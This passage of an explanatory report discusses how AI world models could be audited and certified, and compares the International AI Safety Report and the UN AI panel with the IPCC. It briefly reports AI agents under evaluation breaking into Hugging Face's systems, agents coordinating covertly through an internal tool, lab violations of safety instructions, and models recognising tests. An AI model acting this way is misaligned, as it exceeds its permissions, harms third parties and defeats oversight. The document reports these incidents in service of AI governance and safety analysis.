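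AI-written models bring a different problem, because automatic checks can pass a model that is wrong. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a preprint led by the company Quome, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write small simulators as code. Their software accepted a program only if it passed checks, such as whether it ran and obeyed certain declared rules. In three simple worlds with known rules, the accepted programs were exactly right in all 24 simulations of 20 steps. But when the researchers used a weak language model, the checks accepted every program and none was completely correct. The group concludes that the checks establish agreement with the declared rules, which may themselves be wrong. This difference between consistency and correctness is easier to see in a toy world, where researchers know the right answer, than in a grid.

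Auditors will also have far less time than climate assessors. The physical science volume of AR6 took 40 months, and ARIA's plan for the machine-learning part of its programme became outdated in under two years. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. If agents revise 1,000 of a world model's assumptions in a day and an expert can properly check 50 in that time, keeping up takes 20 experts.

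Version control can reduce this work by showing which parts have changed, so that auditors recheck only those parts and whatever depends on them. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because n in the formula is smaller. With ε at 0.001, the guarantee for one day (48 half hours) is 95%, compared with 37% for three weeks. But the risk still adds up from day to day if the errors stay in the model, so renewal helps only if somebody has used the new data to correct the model in the meantime.

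## Who could review: assessment bodies that already exist for AI

Someone would have to run the audits, keep the sealed tests and decide whether a world model is good enough. The International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations already assess the evidence about AI. Both do some of what the IPCC does for climate science, but they give governments much less control over the text.

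### The International AI Safety Report

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the science. The interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025 (UK government, 2024). Two shorter updates followed, then a second edition in February 2026. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations.

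The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. The Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each participating government nominates one expert to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice during drafting to comment. Panel members cannot remove text, but those who still disagree with the near-final version can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The procedure does not include an open call for reviewers like the IPCC's, or require the Chair to publish comments and replies.

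29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative for the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content, according to the report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They synthesise existing research and do not cover military uses of AI. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

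More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. After the appointments, governments have no say over what the panel writes. The panel's *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

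Governments argued over this independence, according to Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that does not explain how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure, so the members have to write their own.

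The panel's members produced the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) within about three months of their first meeting and released it on 1 July. It represents a "broad consensus", and members don't have to endorse every point. They describe it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which comes after the report. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

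They have also published one brief, about an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, in an advance unedited version.

### Comparison with the IPCC

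| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About 13 months | One year, as planned |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment | None |
| Unpublished company evidence | Seldom needed, since climate model output is public | No right to demand it | No right to demand it |
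| Method | Assesses research | Assesses research | Assesses research |

Neither AI body can reach the kind of deadlock that has delayed the IPCC's timetable, but governments can more easily dismiss findings they never approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that a council of governments could amend and approve the UN reports by a two-thirds majority and record dissent in footnotes. A few governments could not have blocked a report under this rule, but such a majority could have deleted findings it disliked. The IPCC's consensus rule has not prevented deletions either.

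The lack of access to company evidence is a more serious weakness. Anyone who doubts a claim about climate models can download the output from the CMIP archive and repeat the analysis. The UN Panel writes in its preliminary report that government experts mainly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share. AI has no independent assessment like the ones for medicines and aircraft, so assurance depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

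Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests on a system and the system fails 8. If the company publishes only 25 of the results, including 2 of the failures, assessors will see a failure rate of 8% instead of 20%. They cannot correct for this by reading more carefully, and a second assessment body that reads the same publications will make the same mistake.

The two AI bodies also share a leader, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for some of its central arguments, including the dilemma that policymakers must act before the evidence is clear. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews, much as agreement between related climate models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

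### The case for an IPCC for AI

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that commentators have often compared the UN Panel to the IPCC. Supporters hope the Panel can give governments a shared set of facts. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue that countries with different interests need a common scientific understanding before they can act together. They credit the Safety Report with doing a lot in a short time, but think its scope and set of participants were too narrow.

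The argument for a shared assessment is strongest for countries that do not build advanced AI. In the Panel's view, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without a shared assessment, they would have to rely on the companies that build the models or on those companies' home governments.

### AI moves faster than an assessment

The most common objection is that these assessments are too slow. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grew by roughly 35 to 70% in the three months the members spent on their preliminary report. The tasks would become three to eight times as long between yearly reports, and a six-year IPCC cycle would cover at least ten doublings.

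Both bodies therefore publish between their main reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* went further, suggesting reports every six months and extra ones when needed, with working groups releasing preliminary drafts first. Publishing between main reports helped in the Panel's first year. In July the members wrote that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings. By September Bengio could describe an incident "in a real system, not a laboratory", and the brief had updated the assessment within weeks.

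Oweke points out that the briefs, which come out faster than the annual reports, also undergo less scientific scrutiny. Fast publication makes most sense for reporting what happened in an incident, and less sense for judgements that need years of evidence.

### No agreed literature

Critics also doubt that there is a settled body of research to assess. The preliminary report has 386 references, many of them preprints, while the physical science volume of AR6 cites over 14,000 works. The Safety Report's procedure allows some sources that are not peer-reviewed, because the field moves too quickly. The measurements are unreliable too. The UN Panel notes that AI systems may have memorised the answers to public tests, may recognise when they are being tested, and score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which then cannot distinguish between highly capable systems.

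Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel warns against relying on developers' own tests and then bases many of its claims about capabilities on them. They also think the Panel's members smoothed over their disagreements, although their mandate includes documenting them. They would like the members to explain how they reach decisions when they disagree, and to grade their confidence in each finding. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

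Disagreement alone is a poor reason not to assess a field. The IPCC assesses ice-sheet collapse although experts cannot agree on its probability, and its readers benefit from knowing that the experts disagree. In September, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The September brief also separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. Selective publication is harder to deal with than disagreement, because assessors cannot describe a test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

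### Who pays and who sits on the panel

Oweke reports that four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Governments in the negotiations broadly agreed that the Panel should be independent of these companies, but they also wanted members who understand the newest systems, many of whom work there. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain support the Panel's work, as does a private fund, the Omidyar Network Fund.

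Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They ask for the amount and conditions of each donation, a declaration of interests from every member, and a standing committee that can exclude a member from a decision. An IPCC committee reviews its authors' disclosures but keeps them confidential. The AI Panel needs to be more open, because a company's fortunes may depend directly on what members write about its products. This is rarely the case when climate scientists assess climate models.

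### What a certifying body would need

Both bodies assess the capabilities and risks of AI, but neither certifies world models or could stop anyone from using one. The UN Panel states that it will not set rules or enforce standards. The closest thing to a certifying body is a proposed international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted the call for such an institution on 21 September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

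A body that certified world models would need more than an assessment panel does. The requirements below are inferences from how climate modellers and regulators in other industries work.

It would first need a register where developers enter each world model before testing it, with its exact version, the system it describes, the conditions it is meant for, and the code, data and AI systems behind it. Otherwise, a developer could keep submitting new versions until one passed. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries ten flawed versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An examiner who sees only the successful version would not know about the other nine. A certificate should cover only the registered version, so that a developer who changes a constant has to report it.

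The body would then need test suites and people to run them. Developers could practise on public tests, but the body would have to keep others sealed and replace them regularly, since each use reveals something about them. This is expensive, and the UN Panel already complains that few organisations have invested enough in measuring AI. The Panel relies on volunteers, donations and a small secretariat, which would not be enough to run thousands of simulations. A certifying body would also need a legal right to data from companies and from operators such as grid companies, because it could not build realistic tests from published research alone.

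The tests should cover the AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself. dpa-AFX reports that in the incident at OpenAI, agents in separate runs coordinated through an internal software tool that nobody had designed for communication. A proof that the agents could not cooperate, based on a world model that left out this tool, could have been logically correct and still wrong about the real agents. Testers would have to attack the real environment to find such omissions, because a simulation built from the world model would leave out the same tool.

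The third requirement is the power to refuse certification. An IPCC author can write "medium confidence" and leave the decision to governments, but a certifying body has to approve or reject a model. Its refusal would have an effect only if the law barred operators from using uncertified models for specified purposes, such as running a power grid. Some government would have to pass that law, and an international body would need many governments to pass one.

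The body would also need a rule for what happens when its experts disagree. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 30% chance of finding a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 83%, but the chance that at least three do is only 16%. If the reviewers voted without discussing their findings, a majority would usually approve the flawed model. Discussion would help, but not always, as the IPCC's Himalayan glacier error showed. A safer rule would block the certificate until somebody has answered every specific objection in writing. This would cause delays, which can also do harm if the AI system would have prevented power cuts.

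Finally, the body would need a rule for withdrawing a certificate. It could set an expiry date and list the events that suspend the certificate earlier, such as an outcome the model had ruled out or a flaw in a component it shares with other models. The register would show which other certificates depend on that component. Operators would have to report such events, much as the EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

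Governments can already force a withdrawal without such a rule. Tucker and colleagues describe how a US export-control directive in June 2026 forced the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Officials imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion. An operator who relies on a world model needs to know in advance what would trigger a withdrawal, how much time it would have to switch to a backup, and what evidence would restore the certificate.

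The people who issue a certificate should not also investigate failures, since they may be reluctant to find that they were wrong. In American aviation, one agency certifies aircraft and another investigates accidents. The UN Panel could perhaps review a certifying body's methods from outside, which would fit its mandate better than issuing certificates. The Panel's future is not settled, however, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027.
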